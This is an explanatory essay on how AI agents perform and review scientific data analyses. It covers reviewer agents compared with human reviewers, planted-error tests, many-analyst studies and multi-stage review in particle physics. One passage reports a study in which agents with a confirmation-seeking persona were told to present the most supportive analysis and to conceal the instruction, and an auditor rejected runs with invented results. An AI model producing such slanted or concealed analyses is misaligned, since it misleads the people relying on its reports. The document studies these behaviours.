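The agent society had the same limitation. Maier reports that agents reproduced every claim they tested when they recalculated headline findings from the saved output. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. A rerun would not catch this error, because the numbers in those abstracts could all be right.

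The benefit of a reviewer also depends on which errors the agent still makes. In *Beyond fabrication*, the rate of mismatch between paper and code was 56 to 84% for six of the nine agents, 28% for the one listed as opus-5.5, 16% for sol-5.6 and 0% for astra-6. A reviewer that compares papers with code could repair many errors by the six weakest agents. With astra-6, it would have had no mismatches to repair, so any change it caused could only have done harm.

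## Reviewer agents compared with human reviewers

The tests of GUIDE and FactReview took their reference answers from NICE's guidelines and human annotators. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared reviewer agents with people who had reviewed the same data analyses. Each of four agents missed about two thirds of the problems that people had raised, but the agents also found serious programming errors that the people had overlooked. Most of the agents' many other objections have not been checked, so the study provides little information about false alarms.

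### Models with a hidden state

The analyses were 72 final projects from a graduate course on time series at the University of Michigan. Each small group of students found a dataset, analysed it and submitted a report with the source code. About five other students reviewed each project anonymously. The instructor then evaluated their reviews, added points and published a combined list of weaknesses.

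The projects use partially observed Markov process (POMP) models, which describe systems that researchers can only observe indirectly. In an epidemic, the hidden state might be the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, while the data y are the cases reported each week. A process model describes how the hidden state changes, and a measurement model gives the probability of the data for a given state. The likelihood of the parameters θ, such as the infection rate, is the probability of the whole series:

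L(θ) = p(y₁; θ) × p(y₂ | y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂; θ) × …

These factors are hard to calculate exactly, so analysts use a particle filter. It simulates many possible epidemics and calculates how probable the week's reported cases would be in each one. The average of these probabilities estimates that week's factor. The filter then copies the epidemics that fit the data well, drops most of the others and moves on to the next week. Analysts look for the θ that gives the highest likelihood.

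A mistake in the measurement model can go unnoticed because other parameters compensate for it. Suppose 1,000 people are infected at any time and each infection lasts two weeks, so about 500 people catch the disease every week. If doctors report 100 cases a week, the reporting rate is 20%. A program that compares the reports with the 1,000 current infections instead of the 500 new ones will estimate 10%, and the fit may still look good. One student project contained this kind of mistake, and all four agents found it. The human reviewers noticed only that the noise in the model might be wrong.

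### Four agents and six codes

All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could read and run the project's code but had no internet access, and each review could contain at most 15 points.

- **Baseline** had no special guidance.
- **CourseGuided** had a 13-item checklist for POMP analyses and a summary of the course material, including common errors.
- **MetaSkill** had the checklist and could write new procedures for itself as it went from project to project.
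- **Orchestrator** had the checklist, audited its first draft and then challenged every point. Only points that survived went into the review.

Other language-model agents extracted the separate concerns from each human review and matched them with the agents' points. Two points matched if they were about substantially the same problem, even in different words. Each point received one of six codes:

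| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The agent called it major, and no human raised it |
| B | The agent called it major, and a human also raised it |
| C | The agent called it minor, and no human raised it |
| D | The agent called it minor, and a human also raised it |
| E | A human raised it, and the agent did not |
| F | The agent and the human contradicted each other (left out of the analysis) |

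Lee and colleagues checked the matches in 20 projects by hand. Of 231 matches, 173 were clear, 41 were disputable and 17 were wrong. They did not check for matches that the software had missed. In the epidemic project, for example, the software did not match the humans' suspicion about the noise with the error that may have caused it.

### The share of human findings that agents missed

The share of human concerns that an agent missed is E/(B + D + E). The published counts give these results for the four years in which the course took place:

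| Agent | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0% | 63.5% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 69.4% |
| CourseGuided | 61.6% | 58.7% | 75.2% | 68.6% | 66.1% |
| MetaSkill | 63.5% | 60.6% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| Orchestrator | 74.1% | 58.5% | 69.7% | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The differences between the agents are small and inconsistent. Orchestrator was the worst in 2021 and the best by a small margin in 2022. A Friedman test, which ranks the agents within each project, gives p = 0.36. The rise over time may be due to more thorough human reviews, since the average number of human concerns per project grew from 5.3 in 2021 to 9.3 in 2025.

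These figures also compare one agent with a whole panel. A single student would probably have missed much of the combined list too, but the individual reviews are not public, so this can't be checked. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of journal papers in which AI feedback overlapped with a human review about as much as two human reviews did with each other.

The domain guidance changed what the agents looked for. In 2021, CourseGuided objected in about 13 of 16 projects that the students had not compared their model with a simpler one, while Baseline never raised this objection. Lee and colleagues conclude that guidance redirects an agent's attention without making the review more complete. The limit of 15 points per project made this outcome likely, because Baseline and CourseGuided both averaged 14.9, so an objection from the checklist usually had to displace another one. Without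 the limit, the guidance might have added findings.

Orchestrator's challenge step had a clearer effect on the length of the reviews. Orchestrator raised 800 points in total, compared with 1,071 for CourseGuided. Only slightly fewer of its points matched a human concern (180, compared with 194), but far fewer matched none (620, compared with 877). A good filter against false alarms would produce this pattern, but some of the missing points may have been real errors that the students had overlooked. Orchestrator also did not have the course material, which may explain part of the difference.

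### Problems that only one side found

All four agents missed 271 of the human concerns. Lee and colleagues had Claude sort these by theme:

| Theme | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 |
| Interpretation of statistical results | 77 |
| Presentation and graphs | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 |

Many of these human concerns would not change a result, so the share that reviewer agents missed does not measure the share of errors they missed. For example, one reviewer wanted more background on the epidemic in California and Texas, and another objected to numbers typed by hand into the report.

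The interpretation errors matter more. In one project, the students calculated a profile likelihood by fixing one parameter at a series of values and finding the best fit for all the others at each value. They attributed the flat curve to the search procedure or a nonlinear likelihood. A human reviewer pointed out that two parameters may compensate for each other, as M and H do in the supernova problem. In that case, more computing time would not help, because the data contain too little information about the parameter.

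Some of the human reviewers' findings depended on information the agents could not get. When the number of susceptible people in one model dropped suddenly, a human reviewer searched the news and learned that a single facility in Atlanta had reported a backlog of about 12,000 cases. An agent without internet access could at most have noticed that the drop was odd.

The agents were strongest on code, which human reviewers often do not read closely. In one project, students added immigration to an epidemic model but never rebuilt the model object, so the program almost certainly kept running the old version, making their comparison of the two models meaningless. Only Baseline found this error. In another project, the number of people losing immunity depended on how many were infected instead of how many had recovered. All four agents found that error, but only Baseline and CourseGuided noticed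 that the program also did not subtract these people from the recovered group. MetaSkill's suggested correction was wrong.

MetaSkill also shows a risk of letting an agent write its own domain module. After one review, it wrote a procedure that treats likelihood comparisons as invalid whenever the models describe the observations differently. It later applied this rule to a project on financial data, where the comparison was flawed for a different reason. The course material warns against this generalisation, and CourseGuided, which had that material, explained the flaw better.

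### Catch rates on known errors

Agents do much better in tests where researchers know the errors in advance and count how many a reviewer finds. In a preprint, a team led by Ruslan Rust tested 15 models on clinical papers with 14 types of methodological error. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for human reviewers, according to the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Two other Claude models graded the reviews, which could have favoured Opus, although they had a fixed answer key.

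*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best catch rate on economics papers with a single known error rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The rate was lower when a paper contained several errors, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person should check the result. Sonnet 4.6 is not among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer models might also match more of the human concerns in the student projects.

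However, planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in papers, in one case by changing a speed-up to 2.5 times in the abstract while leaving it at 2.25 in the results. A careful reader can find this contradiction without understanding the method. When an analysis agent makes a silent error, the abstract and the results usually contain the same wrong number, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

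### 872 disputed errors in astrophysics

A high catch rate is of limited use if most of an agent's points are wrong. 895 of Baseline's 1,070 points about the student projects (84%) matched no human concern. Lee and colleagues verified several of the agents' unmatched findings as real bugs, but these were selected cases, so they don't show how many of the 895 were correct. All four agents correctly said that one graph was not a true profile likelihood, but they exaggerated the problem, because analysts use such graphs as a first approximation.

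A larger dispute about false alarms arose in November 2026, when a list of 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers circulated online. Casey Handmer had produced the list with Claude Opus 5.5, and his announcement mentioned 50,000 audited papers. *In defense of astrophysics*, by the computer scientist Durrett (2026), explains that most of these papers received only a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that this screen found very little. The 872 listed errors came from a detailed check of just 659 papers, including the 200 most cited.

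Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the entries for Durrett. The first concerned a 2015 study that compared simulated galaxies with observations. According to the audit, the two agreed only if one mixed different calibrations of the observations. Torrey thought the study's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he did not consider it an error. He added that the audit's own correction gave too much weight to a calibration that specialists generally avoid. Torrey had co-written a paper critical of the original claim, so he had little obvious reason to defend it.

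Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own. His examples support his view that the list needs expert checking, but they are not enough to estimate what share of it is wrong. Torrey looked at papers he already knew, and critics tend to publish clear failures. Entries 1 and 4, which Durrett discusses in detail, both concern simulations of galaxies and share an author. Even if five entries drawn at random had all been false alarms, the result would establish with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of the list was false, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. A random sample of 100 entries would give the share to within about ten percentage points. As of early December, Handmer does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism.

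Even that sample would not give the false-alarm rate, which also depends on how many correct claims the audit examined. If the 659 papers contained 20 checkable claims each, or about 13,000 in total, the audit would have rejected only about 3% of the correct claims even if half of its 872 alarms were false.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives a better idea of how reliable such alarms can be. Experts checked 316 mistakes that a GPT-5 tool had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. The tool flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so at that precision about 0.8 flags per paper would be false. It looked only for objective mistakes, whereas the first astrophysics entry depended on how closely a simulation must agree with observations to count as a match.

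In mathematics, people can often check whether a reported mistake is real by following the proof. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and he found that all five were real. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to reliably estimate how often the AI's reports are correct.

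### A reviewer that approves too much

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, measured both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. They built a system that reviews proposals for telescope time and tested its final stage on the abstracts of 13,411 successful proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope. Rejected proposals are not public, so they made a degraded copy of each abstract as a substitute. They deleted about a third of the sentences, shuffled the rest, replaced some details with vague phrases and sometimes cut off the end. The system ran on Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model.

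| Version | Good proposals accepted | Degraded proposals rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% | 69.1% |
| Two reviewers and a meta-review | 80.5% | 48.2% | 64.3% |
| The same with a verification stage | 87.1% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the full system accepted 87% of good proposals. Like FactReview's coverage, this figure means little on its own, because the system also accepted more than half of the degraded proposals. It accepted about 70% of all proposals, although only half were good. Overall accuracy was also slightly lower than with a single reviewer.

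Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a reviewer's strictness from its ability to tell good work from bad. The usual measure is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For a single reviewer, the catch rate is 58.5% and the false-alarm rate is 20.2%, which gives d′ = 1.05. The full system has rates of 46.7% and 12.9%, and its d′ is also 1.05. The extra reviewer and the verification stage therefore did about as much as telling the single reviewer to be more lenient. With two reviewers and no verification, d′ was only 0.81, so the verification stage seems to have repaired damage from the meta-review.

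Overall accuracy also depends on the share of proposals that are good. If 90% were good, the full system would be 83.0% accurate and the single reviewer 77.6%, so the full system, which is more lenient, would look better, although accepting every proposal would score 90%. If only 20% were good, the full system would fall to 54.8% and the single reviewer to 62.7%. A designer therefore needs both columns of the table and an estimate of how much of the work is wrong before review.

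Wang and colleagues point out that the degraded abstracts still describe attractive targets from successful proposals. A reviewer could reasonably accept a badly written proposal for good science, so the low rejection rate may overstate how lenient the system would be with proposals that a real panel had rejected.

### Shared blind spots

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had an agent revise proposals in response to the reviews. The acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision. But the same model wrote and judged the revisions, so part of the increase may have come from the model rating text like its own more highly.

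*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This was more common when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and also when both were more accurate. A reviewer agent that uses another developer's model may therefore help, but less so as models improve.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by up to 15 small models. On one dataset, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those from two different models 0.59. Averaging two equally accurate answers multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation. A second answer from the same model would therefore reduce the variance by about 5%, one from a different model by about 20%, and an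 independent one by 50%. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. This conflicts with the multiple-choice result, perhaps because the tasks and measures differ.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation between different developers' models, averaging 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of the correlation may come from the events being unpredictable. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they are wrong by the same amount without sharing a misconception.

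None of these three studies tested reviewers, and finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini caught most of its own wrong answers but also raised many false alarms. Different models can still omit the same things, as GUIDE's two agents did.

The student projects provide some evidence that the reviewer agents shared blind spots. If the four agents had missed human concerns independently, at the overall rates in the table, all four would have missed about 21% of the concerns (0.694 × 0.661 × 0.659 × 0.683), or roughly 118. In fact, all four missed 271. Some concerns were probably hard for any reviewer, and others needed information that the agents lacked, so the common base model can't explain the whole difference. Still, giving copies of Sonnet 4.6 different instructions produced much less variety than four independent reviewers would have.

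People wrote these projects, so the agents may not be as good at finding bugs in code that the same model wrote. To test this, researchers could have Sonnet 4.6 and an equally capable model from another developer review the same set of analyses by Sonnet 4.6. Experts could then check every problem that either reviewer flagged and a sample of the work that both approved.

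## Many AI analysts on the same dataset

A reviewer usually sees one analysis at a time, and even a perfect reviewer could approve two that contradict each other. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. One question was how fast trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found a decline of about 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Dollar volume is the number of shares times their price, so both results can be right if the price rose by about 11% a year.

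In most research, the choices that separate two analyses are harder to see. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to look for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to look for evidence of no association. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, but their prompts suggested different choices.

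| | Looking for an association | Looking for none |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Adults with the necessary measurements | Adults with complete records, or a subgroup |
| Survey weights, which correct for over-sampled groups | Used | Ignored |
| Adjustment | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass | Mainly age and sex |
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval) | −0.045 (−0.068 to −0.023) | +0.005 (−0.050 to +0.060) |

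Researchers publish both kinds of analysis, though a strict reviewer would object to ignoring the weights. The conclusions conflict more than the numbers do, because the first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval. The second analysis therefore did not rule out the association the first one found. The effect is tiny on a scale from 0 to 27.

Human analysts also disagree. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, within a set tolerance.

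### Five personas and 4,946 analyses

Agents make it easy to repeat such experiments and to vary the analyst's attitude. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents test three hypotheses: that soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to the ideology they claim. Each agent had to estimate a specified quantity, which prevented disagreements like the one between dollars and shares. It could still choose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which model to fit.

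Each agent ran on one of four base models and had one of five personas. The standard persona was neutral, the negative one expected the hypothesis to be false, and the positive one expected it to be true. The confirmation-seeking persona had to search widely and present the most supportive analysis it could defend. Agents with the fifth persona, a stronger version of the fourth, had this as their main goal and were told not to mention the exercise in their reports.

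Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited every run by reading the full transcript, including the code and its output. It rejected analyses with problems such as invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the share the auditor rejected.

| Base model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
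| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

AI analysts given the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those given the negative persona, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 points on the programming data. Screening narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. The difference between the negative and positive personas was modest, so the large gap mostly shows the effect of telling an analyst to look for support. A user who only hints at the expected answer would probably shift the results much less.

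People can exploit the variation even with a neutral prompt. Suppose 20% of the approved analyses run with such a prompt support a hypothesis. Someone who runs ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one that supports it (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and can report only that one. A reviewer that catches more errors wouldn't help, because the problem is the omission of the other nine analyses, which the reviewer never sees.

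It is also uncertain how many of the approved analyses were sound. Bertran and colleagues consider comprehensive human review impractical, and the auditor used the same base model as some of the analysts. In under 1% of analyses, an agent's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the effect went the other way. The auditor missed some of these errors, so the researchers corrected them with ordinary code that compared each verdict with its estimate.

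Fixing the analysis choices in advance can remove much of the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from an earlier soccer study, the estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the agents could deviate from the specification. This was only one specification, and the agreement doesn't show that the team had chosen well.

### Peer review among 150 agents

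Gao and Xiao used their trading data to test whether reviewer agents bring analysts' estimates closer together by pointing out the best method. They ran 100 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, and measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. For trading volume, this range was 10.69 percentage points a year. Among agents that counted the same thing, it was at most 0.25 points, so nearly all the disagreement came from the choice of what to count.

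Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents then revised their work. About 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on each of the six questions. Overall, slightly more estimates moved away from the median than towards it.

The agents then read the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the range shrank by 80 to 99%, apparently because they copied the reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right method.

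### Listing the choices instead of sampling them

Running 150 agents also wastes effort, because most of them rediscover the same few options. Gao and Xiao therefore built a second system that lists the options once and tests them systematically. It starts from a published paper's data and code and first checks that it can reproduce the main result. Four stages follow:

1. **Brainstorm:** one agent lists the choices the authors could have made, such as other samples, outcomes, control variables and statistical methods. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
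2. **Validation:** another agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also fixes the method for calculating p-values before any agent has seen an estimate. Across ten papers, it rejected 281 of 1,857 options.
3. **Implementation:** a third agent writes a script that runs the selected combinations.
4. **Code review:** a fourth agent compares the script with the approved list and the raw data. A fault that makes the results untrustworthy, called a blocker, stops the process until the third agent has fixed it.

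The reviewers recorded five blockers and 41 other major faults. One script contained an invalid shuffling procedure labelled as a randomisation test. In another, the real effect had leaked into a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Both scripts would have produced plausible numbers, but the reviewer agent caught both faults before a person checked the work. This is good evidence that the review was worthwhile, but Gao and Xiao did not plant any faults, so the share it missed is unknown.

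### How ten published results held up

The system ran 1,755 specifications (complete combinations of choices) for ten papers from a leading management journal. Gao and Xiao counted how many agreed with the published direction and how many of those were also significant at the 5% level. Five of the ten anonymous papers appear here.

| Paper | Specifications | Same direction | Same direction and significant |
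|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The estimates mostly kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. Paper C studied a treatment that whole areas received together but calculated the uncertainty at a finer level. This can make the standard error too small, for the same reason that treating repeated runs of one task as independent can. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150. Paper E's result came from comparing newly treated units with already treated ones. Without those comparisons, most estimates changed sign.

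In Paper J, 90 of the 91 significant specifications also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened, even though the paper looks fairly robust at 47%. The groups probably differed from the start, and that difference affected nearly all the specifications. A large proportion of analyses can therefore agree even when they have the same fault.

Five of the ten papers described some choice or diagnostic as harmless, or reported a favourable check, but their own data contradicted these claims. Gao and Xiao picked some of the papers deliberately, so these figures are not estimates for the whole journal. A real effect in a small study can also lose significance in many reasonable analyses.

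The measure of robustness depends on the analyst's choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the procedure, it reached the same overall verdict as the first system on six of the ten papers. For paper H, it chose a different method for calculating p-values and found that 38% of the specifications were significant, where the first system had found none. For a paper not shown in the table, the share was 46% instead of 10%, because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control that the first system had included in every specification. At a median cost of $56 per paper, a designer could afford to run both models and combine their lists.

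### Two checks for a yes-or-no answer

A full list of specifications needs a careful reader. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose a simpler procedure that compares how an agent behaves on real data and on data with no pattern to find:

1. Shuffle every column of the table separately. Each column keeps its values, but any relationship between columns disappears.
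2. Make small changes to both the real and the shuffled version that should not affect a competent analyst. These are adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, swapping the names around, and stating beforehand that the answer is probably yes or probably no.
3. Have the agent analyse each version many times and answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Rewolinski and colleagues used 100 runs on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data.
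4. Apply the **Yes check**, which tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers draw 100 of the 100 answers at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the mean. They do this 10,000 times, and the agent passes if fewer than 5% of the means are 50 or below.
5. Apply the **Overlap check**, which tests whether the answers on real data differ from those on shuffled data. If f and g are the smoothed distributions of the two sets of answers, the overlap is

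∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx.

It is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if the value is below 0.2, a threshold the user can change.

An agent that says yes to everything would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check. An agent that answers 40 on real data and 10 on noise would pass the Overlap check because its answers differ between the two, but it would fail the Yes check because 40 is too low to count as a yes.

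To validate the checks, the researchers replaced the outcome in real tables with an artificial one. It was a linear combination of the other variables plus random noise, set so that the variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. With no signal, the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, failed both checks on every dataset. With more signal, its answers generally rose and the overlap fell. On two datasets the answers fell instead, because the artificial relationship ran opposite to the one in the question. The checks therefore respond to real signal, at least when it is linear and the data are clean.

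### Eleven datasets and the agent's confidence

An affirmative conclusion passed both checks on five of 11 real datasets and was not well supported on the other six. On five of those six, the agent's average answer was between 20 and 35, so it usually answered no. However, at least one run answered yes on all 11 datasets, so relying on a single run could still produce a poorly supported yes.

The sixth question was whether schools with fewer students per teacher perform better. The average answer was 55.8, which passed the Yes check, but the overlap with shuffled data was too high, at 0.28. A question about gender and mortgage approval had a lower average (53.5) but passed both checks, with an overlap of 0.10. Neither result is stable, since it took about 50 runs before the school data usually received its final classification and about 100 for the mortgage data. Most of the other datasets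 needed five to ten.

The p-value in the Yes check describes the agent rather than the data. More runs give a more precise estimate of the agent's average answer, but they add no evidence about mortgages. With 100 runs, the mortgage average has a standard error of about 1.6 and is significantly above 50. With 25 runs and the same average, the standard error would be 3.3 and p about 0.15.

Some of the mistakes on shuffled data were basic. One agent, asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, calculated p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 but still answered 80. Other agents tried several tests and based their answers on the most favourable one.

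Asking an agent for a confidence estimate can't replace repeated runs. Rewolinski and colleagues showed each finished analysis to another agent and asked how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The estimates' correlation with the actual share was 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data, where users most need a warning.

### Sixteen runs on the same collisions

Variation between identical runs can decide whether an agent reports a discovery. In *Agents of Discovery* (2026, first released in September 2025), Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues gave agents simulated collisions from the Large Hadron Collider. Of the 122,124 events, 772 came from a hypothetical new particle, and the agents also received a sample with no such events. This task is much simpler than the autonomous analyses of real data from the CMS and LEP experiments in the next section. A researcher agent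 planned the work, a coder wrote programs, and two reviewers checked code and logic. Each configuration ran 16 times.

The particle was always present in the data, but only four of 16 runs with GPT-4.1 and nine of 16 with GPT-5 reported any signal. The p-values for the same data also varied widely. Averaging them would be a poor solution because the runs used methods of very different quality.

One GPT-4.1 run put the share of signal events at almost 100%. The coder had included labels that revealed which file each event came from, so the classifier could separate the files perfectly. The researcher agent noticed that the result was implausible but misidentified the cause, and the same mistake appeared when it repeated the analysis. The code reviewer did not prevent the mistake either time.

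In another run, on a larger dataset with rarer signal, the agent made the opposite mistake and reported no new physics. Its classifier could in principle have made the signal stand out about 30 times more clearly, but the agent saw that most events had scores near 0.5 and concluded that the classifier had found nothing. Most scores should be near 0.5 when only one event in a thousand is signal.

The prompt could also bias agents towards reporting a discovery. When told that a new particle existed and asked for its mass, GPT-4.1 reported masses across the whole permitted range. Some of these reports warned that the result was not significant.

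Jonathon Langford, who reviewed the paper for the journal SciPost (2026), asked how often the agents would claim a discovery in data with no signal. He called this a type 2 error, although statisticians normally call a false discovery type 1. The results in the February 2026 revision still include no such test. Langford also objected to the attention given to one run that came very close to the true mass and signal share, and suggested that with enough runs, one would eventually come close.

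The missing test would be easy to run, because the researchers could draw both samples from events without the particle. But it would need more than the usual 16 runs, because even if none of the 16 claimed a discovery, the true rate of false discoveries could be as high as 17% (95% confidence).

### Errors that every run shares

Repeating an analysis detects instability but not an error that all the runs share. Suppose the runs are wrong by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation s. If the runs vary independently, the expected squared error of the mean of n runs is

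b² + s²/n.

More runs shrink only the second term. In the school example, b is 0.19 (a slope of 0.89 instead of 0.70). If s is 0.05, a typical error is 0.196 with one run and 0.190 with a hundred, so the extra runs would mostly make the wrong answer look precise.

A shared preference among agents can also hide disagreement. When Gao and Xiao repeated the trading experiment with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. Someone who ran only these agents would conclude that the question had one clear answer. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line. No agent used relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had done so. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Using several base models helps, but it wouldn't have revealed a method that none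 of them used.

The sanity checks can miss a related error. If ninth-grade scores did not predict eleventh-grade scores, but the same 50 of 1,000 students had the code −9 in both columns, an agent that left the codes in would calculate a slope of about 0.64 and answer yes every time. Shuffling each column separately would scatter the codes, the slope would drop to about zero, and the agent would answer no. It would pass both checks with a wrong conclusion, because the matching codes are a real pattern in the file. Exposing the error would require shuffling only the genuine scores and leaving the codes in place. The agent would then still answer yes even though the scores were unrelated, but designing this test requires knowing what −9 means.

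## Audits of complete analyses

Most tests so far scored single steps, short questions or a reviewer's verdicts, but a designer needs to know whether the finished analysis is sound. Few researchers have audited finished work, and their results seem to conflict. In particle physics, a system with several layers of review produced results close to most published values. In another test, agents wrote 135 research papers, and 114 of them failed an integrity check. The two studies applied very different standards, and neither compared its system with a version without review.

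### Seven stages of review in particle physics

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes Just Furnish Context (JFC), a harness the team built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave it short prompts and archived collision data. Five of the six analyses in the paper use data from ALEPH, a detector at the former Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). The sixth uses data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, to measure how often Higgs bosons turn into pairs of tau particles.

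JFC has all three kinds of addition. Its domain module consists of written instructions on how such analyses proceed and which conventions apply. For the ALEPH analyses, the agents could also search 575 papers, theses and other documents from the experiment, but the CMS analysis ran without this search. An orchestrator divides the work among other agents, and reviewer agents must approve each stage before the next one starts:

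1. **Strategy:** a panel of four agents reviews the plan.
2. **Exploration:** the analysis agent examines the data and reviews its own work.
3. **Processing:** it selects the relevant collisions and estimates the background, meaning collisions that look like the signal but are not. One agent reviews this.
4. **Expected results:** it runs the statistics on simulated data, and a larger panel reviews the outcome.
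5. **A tenth of the real data:** the same panel reviews the results, and then a person must approve the next step.
6. **All the data:** one agent reviews the results.
7. **Documentation:** a full panel reviews the final report.

The order follows blinding, a practice in particle physics. Analysts settle their methods before they look at the data that would contain the signal, so that they cannot adjust the methods to get the answer they expect.

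One reviewer sees only the original prompt and the work, so that JFC's own instructions don't shape its criticism. Another compares the work with those instructions line by line. From the second stage on, another agent runs deterministic checks on the plots and rejects, for example, negative collision counts. An arbiter weighs all the findings but is not allowed to overrule those checks. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewers may have missed some of the same kinds of error as the analyst.

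The reviewers caught at least one serious overstatement, in the first draft of an ALEPH analysis of how jets of particles split, a measurement nobody had published for this kind of collision. The draft stated that the data ruled out the usual simulations with high significance. The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the revised report omitted it.

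Moreno and colleagues credit the analysis agent with other corrections. In the Higgs analysis, it had written a faulty goodness-of-fit test that made every fit look nearly perfect (p ≈ 0.99). It later switched to the standard test, which the main fit passed only narrowly (p = 0.065). More often, the agents described a problem correctly in the report but did not fix it. In the review formula, such a system can have a high catch rate but a low repair rate.

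The researchers report no runs without reviewers, so nobody knows how many errors a single agent would have left in these analyses, or whether the reviewers ever made a correct result wrong. The researchers leave tests of different instructions, reviewer panels and numbers of review rounds to future work.

### Agreement with published values

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of JFC's estimates with published values, and eight were within two standard errors. This agreement means less when the uncertainties are large. The Higgs analysis estimated a signal strength, which is 1 if the signal is as large as theory predicts and 0 if there is none. JFC's estimate was 1.20 ± 1.13, and the published one is 1.01 ± 0.41. An equally imprecise analysis that found no signal would also have counted as agreement, because it would have been only about 0.8 standard errors from the published value. JFC's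 estimate of the strong coupling constant was almost 10% too low, but this was within its uncertainty of about 17%.

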